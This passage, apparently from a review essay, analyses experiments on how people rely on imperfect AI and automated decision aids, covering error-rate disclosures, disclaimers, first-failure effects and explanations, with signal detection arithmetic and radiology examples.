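At the end, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those who had read no figure came closest to the true 16.7%, with an average estimate of 22.3%, but they also accepted the most wrong advice. The average was 27.3% in the "20% wrong" group and 35% in the "80% correct" group. Answers in the "80% correct" group varied a lot, and a few people may have entered the AI's accuracy instead of its error rate.

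Their threshold was consistent with their estimate of the error rate. Someone with a d' of 2.2 who believes that 22.3% of the advice is wrong, and who considers both kinds of error equally bad, should set her threshold at about −0.57, and the group's was −0.55. The match may be partly luck, since these are group averages and people gave their estimates after the task. But it shows how an accurate overall error rate can mislead people. The AI made no errors on the easy samples but was wrong on half of the close ones, for which the best threshold was zero.

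In fact, its labels on the close samples were useless, because a participant whose instructions made dark samples positive saw "positive" on all twenty, whichever colour was in the majority. Accepting the advice on these samples meant giving the same answer every time. So d' in the table measures how well people could tell the two kinds of sample apart by looking, which is a simpler skill than judging whether advice is right.

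#### Errors or successes?

"20% wrong" and "80% correct" give the same information, so a person who used only the figure would respond the same way to both. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate because only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group given no figure. But the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. Their rates of wrong acceptances were 13% and 20% respectively, and with groups of this size the margin of error on that difference is about 12 percentage points.

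The earlier studies they cite also disagree. Lacson and colleagues found that the framing affected how people used an aid for finding a letter among other letters. Kim and Song gave people AI advice on surviving in a desert and found no difference between the messages "20% error rate" and "80% accuracy". Either message made people trust and follow the AI less than no message did, which suggests that without a message, people assumed it was right more than 80% of the time.

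### The same task with a general warning

The second experiment replaced the figure with a warning. All 198 participants, recruited online, read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error, and half also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and make mistakes. This time the AI was wrong on the samples with 60% dark cells. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 new participants and added a group that read the warning but had no AI.

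| | Errors when the advice was wrong | Errors when the advice was correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, warning | 17% | 6% | 2.5 | −0.30 |
| Experiment 2, no warning | 30% | 6% | 2.1 | −0.51 |
| Experiment 3, warning | 32% | 5% | 2.1 | −0.59 |
| Experiment 3, no warning | 35% | 3% | 2.3 | −0.75 |

*(d' and c are again arithmetic on the group means.)*

In the second experiment, the warning worked about as well as the stated error rate had. Acceptance of wrong advice fell by about 13 points, and people rejected no more correct advice than before. In the third, acceptance of wrong advice fell by 3 points, which was not significant, and d' was slightly lower with the warning than without it.

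The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the margin of error on each fall in wrong acceptances is at least 10 percentage points. When the experiments are combined, participants wrongly accepted 24% of incorrect outputs with the warning and 32% without it, and wrongly rejected 5.6% of correct outputs with the warning and 4.6% without it. The warning therefore raised d', which measures discrimination, by about 0.16 and c, which measures response bias, by about 0.17. The combined evidence for better discrimination is weaker than the second experiment alone suggests.

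Comparison with a group that had no AI shows that the AI's advice did more harm than good, and that the warning removed very little of that harm. Over all 60 samples, participants without the AI made about 1.9 errors, compared with 3.8 for warned participants with the AI, 3.9 for unwarned ones, and 10 for the AI itself. On the samples where the AI would have been wrong, the unassisted group made errors 4% of the time, compared with 32% for people who had both the AI and a warning. The AI did help with the mirror-image samples. The unassisted group misjudged these 13% of the time, so the two kinds of sample may not be equally hard.

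Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people once the AI was off. On the samples where the AI had been wrong, the error rate was then 15% for warned participants, 24% for unwarned participants and 6% for the unassisted group. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from the unassisted group. But the difference between warned and unwarned participants, which is the direct test of the warning, was not significant.

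### Why a radiologist may not respond in the same way

Vicente and Matute acknowledge that these participants could do the task nearly perfectly alone, so anyone who ignored the AI altogether made few errors of either kind. By contrast, the radiologist in the earlier examples would double the number of errors in the pile if a warning led her to ignore the AI.

The errors in the tissue task were also visible, so a participant who doubted a label could check it in seconds by looking at the cells. A radiologist who doubts a label can re-examine the faint shadow on the scan but may see nothing new.

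The AI also failed on only one kind of sample. After catching it once or twice, a participant could work out where it would fail next, so she knew roughly which individual outputs to doubt. A clinical AI may also fail on particular kinds of cases, such as films from patients with old lung scarring, but a radiologist who sees one such error a month, and may never learn the true diagnosis, is unlikely to find the pattern.

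Lay participants may also weigh errors differently from clinicians. Vicente and Matute expected people to resist the AI more when following it meant missing the disease than when it meant raising a false alarm. They found no significant difference in the second or third experiment, and suggest that participants without medical training may not have considered a missed diagnosis worse than a false alarm. Clinicians often do, so it should matter to them which of these errors the AI makes.

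Participants read the message at the start of a task that took about 14 minutes, so these results do not show whether a warning still works in its second month.

### Disclaimers on a language model's answers

On harder tasks, disclaimers have had mixed effects. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people online and asked each to answer two reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in jars shown in two photographs. Participants answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common. One group saw, under each piece of advice, a line beginning "Remember to verify this information". A control group saw the same advice without that line.

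Bo and her co-authors counted only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, they tried several definitions of following the advice. The table uses the middle one, which counts people as following the advice if they moved more than halfway from their own estimate to the AI's.

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, no disclaimer | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
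| Reasoning, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Jars, no disclaimer | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars, disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |

*(d' and c are arithmetic on the published rates. They describe disagreements only, so they are not comparable with those for the tissue task.)*

On the jars, people followed both bad and good advice less often with the disclaimer, and d' did not change, as the threshold account predicts. The results fit that account less clearly under the other definitions of following advice. If any movement towards the AI's number counts as following it, the disclaimer reduced the rate at which people followed bad advice from 85% to 78%, while the rate for good advice stayed at 91%.

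On the reasoning questions, both rates improved. Bo and colleagues found that only the disclaimer, out of three interventions, improved appropriate reliance, and only on this task. They measured this as the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (P = .04). But this ratio also rises when people become stricter about accepting advice, even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad. In the worked example with a d' of 1, moving the threshold from −0.8 to 0 raises the ratio from about 1.5 to 2.2.

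The d' values in the table avoid that problem but are imprecise. Each group had only about 65 disagreements with good advice and 110 with bad advice, all from two questions, and the rise of 0.44 has a margin of error of nearly 0.6. Another result does support better discrimination. With the disclaimer, people's confidence rose less after they followed bad advice than after they followed good advice (P = .04).

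If the disclaimer did improve discrimination, it probably didn't do so by making people check the advice for longer. It changed the time people spent on the advice less than the other two interventions did. The researchers had also asked participants not to consult other sources, so they could not really verify anything.

#### A warning about false statements

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (*Fakes of Varying Shades*, 2024) tested a warning about "hallucinations", false statements that a language model presents as fact. They showed 419 people 18 questions with answers written by GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle falsehood and six contained a glaring one. For example, one question involved a man who was 5 feet 6.5 inches tall. The subtle version gave his height as 5 feet 4, and the glaring version gave it as 7 feet 2. For half of the participants, every answer came with a warning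 that it might contain inaccurate information.

| | True answers judged accurate | Subtle falsehoods judged accurate | Glaring falsehoods judged accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72% | 50% | 27% |
| Warning | 72% | 46% | 23% |

*(The figures for falsehoods are arithmetic from the published rates of correct and "unsure" answers.)*

The warning reduced belief in falsehoods and left belief in true answers unchanged. If it had only made people more reluctant to accept any answer, the share of true answers they judged accurate should have dropped to between 67% and 69%. d' rose from 0.60 to 0.69 for subtle falsehoods and from 1.20 to 1.33 for glaring ones. These gains are small, but they are slightly larger when "unsure" counts as acceptance, so they don't depend on how those responses are classified. The difference between the warning's effects on true and false answers was also statistically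 significant (P = .008).

This experiment supports the second tissue experiment, but it has the same weakness when applied to clinical work. The researchers made the falsehoods by adding fabrications to true answers, and many participants said they recognised them by unverifiable claims, faulty logic or a lack of common sense. Nahar and colleagues point out that a stronger motive to be accurate cannot improve detection without the necessary ability or knowledge. They also asked participants to rate the accuracy of every answer, which directs attention to errors in a way that ordinary work does not. Even then, the warning changed opinions more than actions, since warned participants disliked more of the false answers but did not "like" or share significantly fewer of them.

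In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies of people who use AI to complete a task, and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. For example, Kıyak and colleagues found that the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a measure that focused on the source of the information made people more sceptical of AI in general without significantly reducing the influence of specific false claims. Blanchard and colleagues add that nearly all the studies measure reliance, but few measure whether people became suspicious or checked anything. This makes it hard to say why a warning worked in one task and failed in another.

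### When the AI is worse than people expect

Telling participants how accurate an AI was made a clear difference in an experiment on detecting lies, where some of the AI's advice was very poor. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, used transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. Participants read five transcripts and picked the honest contestant in each. They then saw an AI's picks and could keep their own or switch. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, depending on the group, and only some participants were told its accuracy rate.

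With the AI that was right 20% of the time, participants who did not know its accuracy changed their answers too often and did significantly worse than they did unaided. Those who knew its accuracy avoided this loss. With the 60% AI, participants improved by about the same amount whether or not they knew its accuracy. The 40% AI did not significantly help or harm either group.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be. They conclude that participants over-relied on the poor AIs because they expected too much of them, and that disclosing the 60% figure had no effect because participants already expected roughly that accuracy. Disclosing an error rate should therefore matter most when the AI is less accurate than people expect. This may partly explain why a favourable account of a cancer-risk algorithm did not change English GPs' decisions.

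The threshold account predicts all of these results. Picking one of three contestants at random succeeds a third of the time, so a participant who knows that the AI succeeds a fifth of the time can reject all its picks without reading the transcripts. She then performs exactly as she would unaided, which is roughly how the informed participants performed. To do better, they would have had to recognise the one transcript in five on which the AI was right. Bhattacharya and colleagues predict behaviour with a model in which a person compares her own chance of being right with the AI's and follows whichever is higher. The model does this without a term for how convincing the AI's pick looks on a particular transcript.

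### Sluggish beta

People who believe a stated error rate may still not act on it fully. Signal detection researchers often describe a threshold by β (beta), the ratio of the two curves' heights at that point. When the odds or the consequences of errors change, people in experiments usually move β in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta".

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, describe the finding in laboratory studies of perception and in applied work on factory inspection, military target detection and the reading of dental X-rays. It also appears when people have an alarm to help them. People should use one threshold when the alarm sounds and another when it is silent, and the better the alarm, the further apart the two should be. In most of the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar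 review, people used two thresholds but kept them too close together, so they gave a good alarm less weight than they should have.

This suggests that people who are told an AI's error rate will adjust to it only partly. Take the radiologist from the earlier example who learned that her AI was right 80% of the time, not 95%. Adjusting her threshold fully would reduce her errors from 19.9 to 18.6 in 100, while adjusting it halfway would reduce them to 19.4. The difference is less than one error in 100 because even the right threshold prevents few errors when she is poor at telling the AI's correct outputs from its wrong ones. Partial adjustment would matter more if one kind of error were much worse than the other.

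People also make the reverse mistake of giving useless aids too much weight. Meyer and Kuchar describe a simulated production task in which a red or green light was supposed to help people decide whether to run a process. Participants kept responding to the light even when it was unrelated to the state of the system. The labels on the close tissue samples were also uninformative, and they misled even participants who had a fair idea of the AI's overall error rate. So if a clinical AI has a good record overall but is uninformative on one kind of film, a radiologist who has read its error rate will probably still give its labels on those films some weight.

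## The first failure after a run of correct advice

A clinician's beliefs about an AI also depend on what she has seen it do. A radiologist who has seen thirty correct labels in a row may have stopped thinking about the error rate the hospital gave her. If the AI then makes a glaring mistake, she may think mostly about that mistake.

The *first-failure effect* is the tendency to miss an aid's first error after a run of correct outputs, which results in a wrong acceptance. It is easy to confuse with the *drop in reliance*, which happens only after a person has noticed an error. She then becomes less willing to accept the aid's later outputs, which prevents some wrong acceptances but can also add wrong rejections.

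### Pilots and plant operators

Research on missed failures began with people who supervise machines, such as pilots who trust an autopilot so much that they stop monitoring it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on the wings or tail. An aid helped them make more correct decisions when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than with no aid, mostly because they followed its advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

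Manzey's group in Berlin studied the same question in process control, where researchers can teach students a system in a day or two and log every reading the students open. Their program simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. When something breaks, a red light comes on, and the participant has to identify the fault from gas flows, tank levels and graphs before ordering a repair. Each reading stays hidden until she clicks on it, and then shows for ten seconds. She has to do two side tasks at the same time.

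In the first experiment in the 2012 article, 42 engineering students had an aid that diagnosed each fault and 14 worked without one. The researchers told the aided students that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the next one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so it was not hard to diagnose.

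The aid still reduced errors overall. Aided students made about 0.4 errors on average over all 19 faults, compared with about 1.7 for unaided students. On the 18 faults where the aid was right, aided students diagnosed about 100% correctly and unaided students about 91%, so aided students almost never rejected a correct diagnosis. Their very low threshold for accepting the aid's advice helped them on those 18 faults but was a problem on the one where the aid was wrong.

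Some students had an aid that only named the fault, others had one that also listed the repairs, and a third group had one that carried them out. Wickens (2021) argues in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* that the more automation does for people when it works, the more it hurts them when it fails. Manzey and colleagues did not find this pattern in how often students wrongly accepted the aid's advice. The rates were 43%, 50% and 36%, from the least automated aid to the most, but with 14 students per group only a very large difference would have shown up.

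#### Wrong advice and missing advice

An aid can also fail by giving no advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared this failure with wrong advice in another process-control simulation. Participants with an aid first had several trials in which it made no errors. Then, without warning, it gave one group wrong advice and another group none. A control group never had an aid.

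Both failures made diagnosis slower and less accurate and increased workload, but accuracy fell only somewhat when participants lost the aid and far more when its advice was wrong. This is probably because people with no advice know they have to work out the answer, while people given wrong advice already have one. In a hospital, an AI that visibly goes offline should therefore harm diagnosis less than one that stays online and gives wrong advice.

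That reassurance does not apply to an aid that indicates a normal result by giving no alert. If an AI marks suspicious areas on films, an unmarked film looks like one the AI has cleared.

### First and second failures compared

People may miss the first error after a long reliable run because that error is hard to detect. To show that being first matters, researchers have to compare the first failure with a later one of the same kind. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, did this with 88 students on the spacecraft simulator. The same students make up the sample for the second experiment in the 2012 article. They had all learned to diagnose faults by hand and passed a test, and the researchers warned them all to cross-check every diagnosis.

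The researchers divided the students into four groups of 22. Two groups saw five correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and two saw twenty. Within each pair, one group had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, so the critical error was its second.

| Correct diagnoses before the critical failure | First failure: accepted the wrong diagnosis | Second failure: accepted the wrong diagnosis |
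|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to miss the next failure. The evidence is moderate because it rests on nine people against two. Reichenbach and colleagues report P < .03, while an exact test of the same counts gives about .05.

The length of the reliable run made no significant difference. Reichenbach and colleagues had expected more misses after twenty correct diagnoses than after five, because each success should make people trust the aid more and check it less. Instead, 27% of students missed the aid's first failure when it came after five correct diagnoses, and 14% missed it after twenty. With 22 people in a group, the data are still compatible with a rise of up to about 10 percentage points, but they don't support the idea that people accept steadily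 more wrong diagnoses as correct ones accumulate, at least between five and twenty.

#### A failure teaches people about that kind of failure

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, separated the effect of being told about failures from the effect of experiencing them. They trained 24 students on an earlier version of the simulator (one didn't follow instructions, leaving 23) and told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults in training. The experimenter gave feedback after each training unit to make sure these students knew the aid had failed.

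In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and stayed silent on the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% (8 of 10) missed that fault until the system had reached an extreme state, compared with 18% (2 of 11) of those who had met silent failures in training. The aid handled two more faults correctly and then stayed silent again. This time 22% of the students who had only been warned missed the fault, compared with 18% of the others, so one real failure had brought them close to the trained group when the warning had not. Both groups were very small.

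On the last fault, the alarm sounded but the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. By then every student had met at least two faults that set off no alarm, and those in the other training group had met four. Even so, 74% accepted the wrong diagnosis, and the two groups hardly differed. Bahner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment from the same research group that found the reverse pattern. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for faults the alarm had missed.

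Bahner and colleagues see this as partly good, because people can distrust one function of a system without distrusting all of it. It also means that different functions of the same aid can each have a first failure. A radiologist who has caught her AI overlooking a fracture may be no better prepared for it to mistake old scarring for pneumonia.

#### What the warnings did

All the students in these three Berlin experiments had heard beforehand that the aid could fail. This warning was stronger than a typical disclaimer because it included instructions on what to do about failures. The students could check most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, but between 20% and 74% still accepted the first wrong diagnosis.

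None of the experiments had an unwarned group, so they cannot show how many more people would have missed the failure without a warning. Many people missed it even with a warning, and experiencing a failure can help people catch later ones.

### Three ways to miss the error

A student who accepts a wrong diagnosis may never have opened the readings that contradict it, may have opened them without taking anything in, or may have understood them and still sided with the aid, which psychologists call discounting. Reichenbach and colleagues distinguished these cases by stopping the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical diagnosis, then asking what she had looked at and what it had shown.

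Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not give a clear reason.

Students who seemed to look at a reading without taking it in may instead have taken it in and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. Timing data from Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, in which 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings, make this less likely. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, as people would if they had noticed something odd, but those who missed it spent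 no longer than usual.

A warning could most easily help people who don't check, by telling them to open the readings. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students opened only about 60% of the relevant readings, which left plenty of room for improvement. Students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on the earlier, correctly diagnosed faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. In the two later experiments, students already opened more than 90% of the readings they needed, so a further reminder could not have added much.

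The same reminder does little for someone who looks at the readings without taking them in, because she is already looking. Her log would satisfy an auditor because it shows that she opened every reading. A hospital that measures whether radiologists open the previous scan before accepting an AI's label would likewise miss those who open it without taking it in.

Disclosing an aid's error rate most directly addresses discounting, in which a person notices that the evidence contradicts the aid but sides with the aid anyway. Knowing how often the aid is wrong helps her decide which to believe. Discounting was the least common route to error in this simulator, at one case in eleven. But the readings contradicted the wrong diagnosis unequivocally, so anyone who took them in had little reason to side with the aid. A faint shadow on a film is seldom so clear, so discounting is probably much more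 common among radiologists. Stated error rates may therefore matter more for them than these experiments suggest.

### How a run of successes should change a belief

Some first-failure effects can occur without a lapse of attention. Suppose the hospital tells a radiologist that the AI is wrong on 10% of films, and she gives this figure only as much weight as if it came from ten films, one of which the AI got wrong. Statisticians write such a belief as Beta(1, 9), where 1 is the count of errors and 9 is the count of correct outputs. She updates it by adding each new output to the matching count. Her expected error rate is always the count of errors divided by the total.

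After 30 correct outputs, her belief is Beta(1, 39), and she expects an error rate of 1/40, or 2.5%. If she then notices a failure, her belief becomes Beta(2, 39), and the expected rate rises to 2/41, or 4.9%, which is less than a third of the way back to her initial estimate of 10%.

If she trusts the stated error rate as much as if it came from 1,000 films with 100 errors, the same 30 successes lower her estimate only from 10% to 9.7%, and the failure raises it to 9.8%.

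The earlier formula gives the best decision threshold for each of these beliefs. Suppose her d' is 2 throughout and a wrong acceptance is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection.

| | Expected error rate | Best threshold | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 0.05 | 15% | 17% |
| Rate held loosely, after 30 correct outputs | 2.5% | −0.68 | 37% | 5% |
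| Rate held loosely, after one noticed failure | 4.9% | −0.33 | 25% | 9% |
| Rate held firmly, before or after the failure | about 10% | 0.04 | 15% | 17% |

After thirty correct labels, a radiologist who updates correctly and reads every film with the same skill will still be more than twice as likely to accept a wrong label as she was at the start, because the run of correct advice has lowered her threshold for accepting labels. In return, she rejects far fewer correct ones.

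Disclosing an error rate could prevent this drift if she held to the rate firmly, whereas a vague warning could not. Whether she should hold to it depends on where it came from. If the vendor measured it on thousands of films like hers, thirty successes add little evidence, since an AI with a true error rate of 10% gets 30 in a row right about 4% of the time. Her own thirty films deserve more weight if the vendor measured the rate in another country on another scanner.

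#### Are the observed drops too large?

With the loose belief, one failure doubles the odds she assigns to an error, whenever it happens, because the count of errors goes from one to two. The students in Reichenbach and colleagues' study reacted more strongly. If their d' stayed at 2, the odds they assigned to an error would have to rise nearly sixfold for wrong acceptances to fall from 20% to 5%.

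The students' trust ratings also recovered slowly. Those who saw a wrong diagnosis at the start needed about twenty correct ones before their trust returned to its original level. Under the loose 10% belief, nine correct outputs would bring the expected error rate back to 10%.

Whether this is an overreaction depends on what the students had expected. They had heard only that the aid's reliability was high but not perfect. Someone who took this to mean an error rate of 2%, with as little certainty as before, would start with Beta(0.2, 9.8). One failure would then multiply their estimated odds of an error by six, which is about what the students' behaviour implies. A large drop in reliance may therefore reflect a very favourable first impression rather than a mistake in reasoning. The calculation assumes that the students became stricter but no better at spotting errors, which may not be true.

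### The drop in reliance

The evidence of overreaction is stronger when people give up an aid that is plainly more accurate than they are. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. One task was to predict business students' performance from their application files. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

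*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* links such reactions to a "perfect automation" schema. People expect an automated aid to be flawless, and they often underestimate how reliable an imperfect one is.

Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* made one choice for a whole set of forecasts. They could not accept the model's good forecasts and reject its bad ones, so their choice could not show whether they could tell the two apart. In signal detection terms, those who abandoned the model raised their threshold until they accepted nothing. Participants had also watched a series of imperfect forecasts rather than a single failure after a faultless run, so results from one situation cannot substitute for results from the other.

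#### Better discrimination or a higher threshold?

The students on the spacecraft simulator judged each diagnosis separately, so they could have become better at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones. Some of the evidence suggests that they did. Over twenty correct diagnoses, students who had seen the aid fail early opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. This difference lasted after their trust in the aid had recovered. On this task, an extra reading gives evidence about whether the diagnosis is correct, so it can raise d'.

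But Reichenbach and colleagues do not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses after a failure, so a higher threshold for accepting diagnoses could explain some or all of the fall in wrong acceptances. The groups also took about the same time to verify each diagnosis, which is a little surprising if one group was checking more carefully.

The paper by Bahner and colleagues also omits how often students reported a fault when there was none. Students who had experienced silent failures in training gathered more evidence, opening about 19 readings a minute while the system seemed normal, compared with 14 for the others.

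To settle the question, researchers would need to include plenty of correct outputs after the failure and count how many of them people reject.

### Residents and the order of suggestions

One study of doctors reports both rates. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) gave eight written cases to 38 internal medicine residents at a Dutch university hospital. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, and the residents had 75 seconds to read the case and say whether they agreed. Half saw four correct suggestions followed by four wrong ones, and the other half saw the same cases with the wrong suggestions first.

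| | Correct suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions first | 80% | 37% |
| Wrong suggestions first | 79% | 46% |

*(Arithmetic from the published mean scores. The article's discussion gives 52% for wrong suggestions, which does not match those scores.)*

van den Berge and colleagues had expected residents to accept more wrong suggestions after a run of correct ones, and to reject more correct suggestions after a run of wrong ones. Neither happened. Residents who had just seen four correct suggestions accepted somewhat fewer wrong ones than those who started with them, although that difference could be chance. Given the published standard errors, a true increase of more than about 6 percentage points is unlikely.

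This conflicts with the simulator results less than it seems to, because the procedure never gave residents the right answers. A resident could judge whether a suggestion was correct only from her own reading. The average resident rejected about one of the four suggestions in the correct run and about two in the wrong run, so the two halves of the booklet differed much less to her than to the researchers. The suggestions also did not come from an AI, and four cases may be too few to build a reputation. Van den Berge and colleagues consider that last explanation but point out that other research has established a routine with as few as two repetitions.

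The study also scored the four wrong suggestions together, so it does not isolate the first. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described earlier, has the same limitation. It opened with ten correct suggestions, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so each radiologist's first failure was only one of 12 errors. If radiologists missed the first error 80% of the time and the others 50% of the time, their overall miss rate would be 52.5%, close to the 50% expected with no first-failure effect. The experiment also had no group that started without the ten correct suggestions.

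### What is different in a clinic

There is reason to expect clinicians to miss first failures too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, arises when other tasks compete for attention, and is not overcome by simple practice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* applies the same idea to clinical decision support and argues that people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they are multitasking, and they are near the end of a shift. This is an inference from research on automation, not a measured miss rate for clinicians.

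The largest difference is feedback. In the simulator, a wrong repair leaves the red light on, so a student soon learns that the diagnosis was wrong. A radiologist who accepts a wrong "clear" may not learn of the error for a year, if ever. Until then, she counts the thirty-first output as another success, which lowers her expected error rate to 2.4% when it should have risen to 4.9%. She can go on missing errors without relying on the AI any less, and her growing trust in it will rest partly on the errors she has missed.

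When she does notice a failure, it may deserve more weight than the updating example gives it, because that calculation assumes every film comes from the same population. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a normally reliable AI can go on making confident predictions on kinds of cases that its training data did not cover. If a hospital has just bought a new scanner, the first noticed error may be the start of a series. A radiologist could be right to become much more sceptical that week, even though the AI's record over the past year is excellent.

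How long she waits for a first failure depends on the AI's accuracy. At an error rate of 10%, it comes on average at the tenth film, probably on her first morning, and the first twenty labels are all correct only about one time in eight. At 1%, the average is the hundredth film. But the students who had learned to expect silent alarms were still unprepared for a wrong diagnosis. If clinicians also learn about failures one kind at a time, a radiologist can be familiar with her AI's common mistakes and still meet a rare one as a first failure years later.

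## Experiments that give information about the individual case

A written explanation, a marked region or a confidence score can differ from film to film, unlike an error-rate disclosure. If the threshold account is right, this kind of information can help clinicians tell the AI's right outputs from its wrong ones, but only if it differs between the two.

Suppose an explanation makes correct labels more convincing by *a* standard deviations and wrong labels more convincing by *b*, shifting the two bell curves by those amounts. If the radiologist still accepts every label above the same level of *x*, *d'* rises by *a* − *b*, and *c* falls by (*a* + *b*)/2 because the midpoint between the curves rises by that amount. An explanation that is equally persuasive for right and wrong labels therefore has the same effect as praising the AI, which is that she accepts more of both. Her discrimination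 improves only if *a* is larger than *b*. Ideally, *b* is negative, so the explanation of a wrong label makes her doubt it.

### Boxes and typical examples on chest X-rays

An experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024 compared two kinds of explanation of an AI's advice. In it, 220 US physicians (132 radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine) each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right on six and wrong on two. Some physicians saw *local* explanations, which were boxes around the areas of the X-ray that supposedly supported the diagnosis. The others saw *global* explanations, which showed the X-ray next to a typical example of the disease the AI had named.

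| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis when the advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| d' | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| c | −1.09 | −0.85 |

*(d' and c are arithmetic on the published counts. They treat every wrong diagnosis on a film with wrong advice as a wrong acceptance.)*

Part of the difference is that physicians who saw boxes were more willing to accept any advice. They agreed with more of the correct advice and, if anything, slightly more of the wrong advice. But if the boxes had only lowered the threshold for accepting advice, leaving d' at 0.41, the same rise in agreement with correct advice should have raised acceptance of wrong advice from 74% to 85%, and it rose only to 76%. Taken at face value, the boxes made correct advice 0.41 standard deviations more convincing and wrong advice 0.08, so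 physicians also got better at telling correct advice from wrong.

The evidence for the lower threshold is stronger than the evidence for better discrimination. The margin of error on the rise in d' is about as large as the rise itself, even if each physician's eight decisions are treated as independent.

A physician can reject wrong advice and still choose another wrong diagnosis, as in the mammography experiment, so accuracy is not the same as acceptance. If that happened on 10 films in 100 with global explanations and never with local ones, the true rates of wrong acceptance would be 64% and 76%. d' would then be about 0.7 for both, and the boxes would have changed only the threshold.

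The researchers report a significant interaction between the type of explanation and the correctness of the advice. This does not by itself show better discrimination, because a pure drop in the threshold would also produce an interaction. On their log-odds scale, boxes raised accuracy by 0.86 when the advice was correct and lowered it by 0.23 when the advice was wrong. The interaction is the sum of the sizes of these effects, 1.09, whereas better discrimination depends on the first being larger than the second.

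Another result suggests a change in the threshold. Physicians who saw boxes spent about four seconds less on the advice, and a measure of how quickly they sided with the AI rose by nearly the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. But that measure combines speed with agreement, so it would rise if physicians decided sooner, even if they agreed no more often.

Three radiologists prepared the boxes for both the correct and the wrong advice, so a physician could not recognise wrong advice by the style of its box. She had to look inside the box and judge whether the disease was there. Every group saw an explanation with the advice, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

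### A biased model that revealed its mistake

Some explanations contain a much stronger clue that the output is wrong. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, in which clinicians saw six AI diagnoses with or without explanations. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports 572 participants from hospitals in 13 US states.

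Systematically biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the AI was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have exposed the problem, but the accuracy of clinicians who saw the explanations still did not recover.

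This is an important failure for the prediction, because the information was about the individual case and did differ when the AI was wrong. To use it, a clinician has to recognise what the AI was responding to, know that it has no bearing on the diagnosis, and conclude that she should distrust this output. She may not even be able to tell from a highlighted patch over the ribs whether the AI responded to the bone or to the lung behind it.

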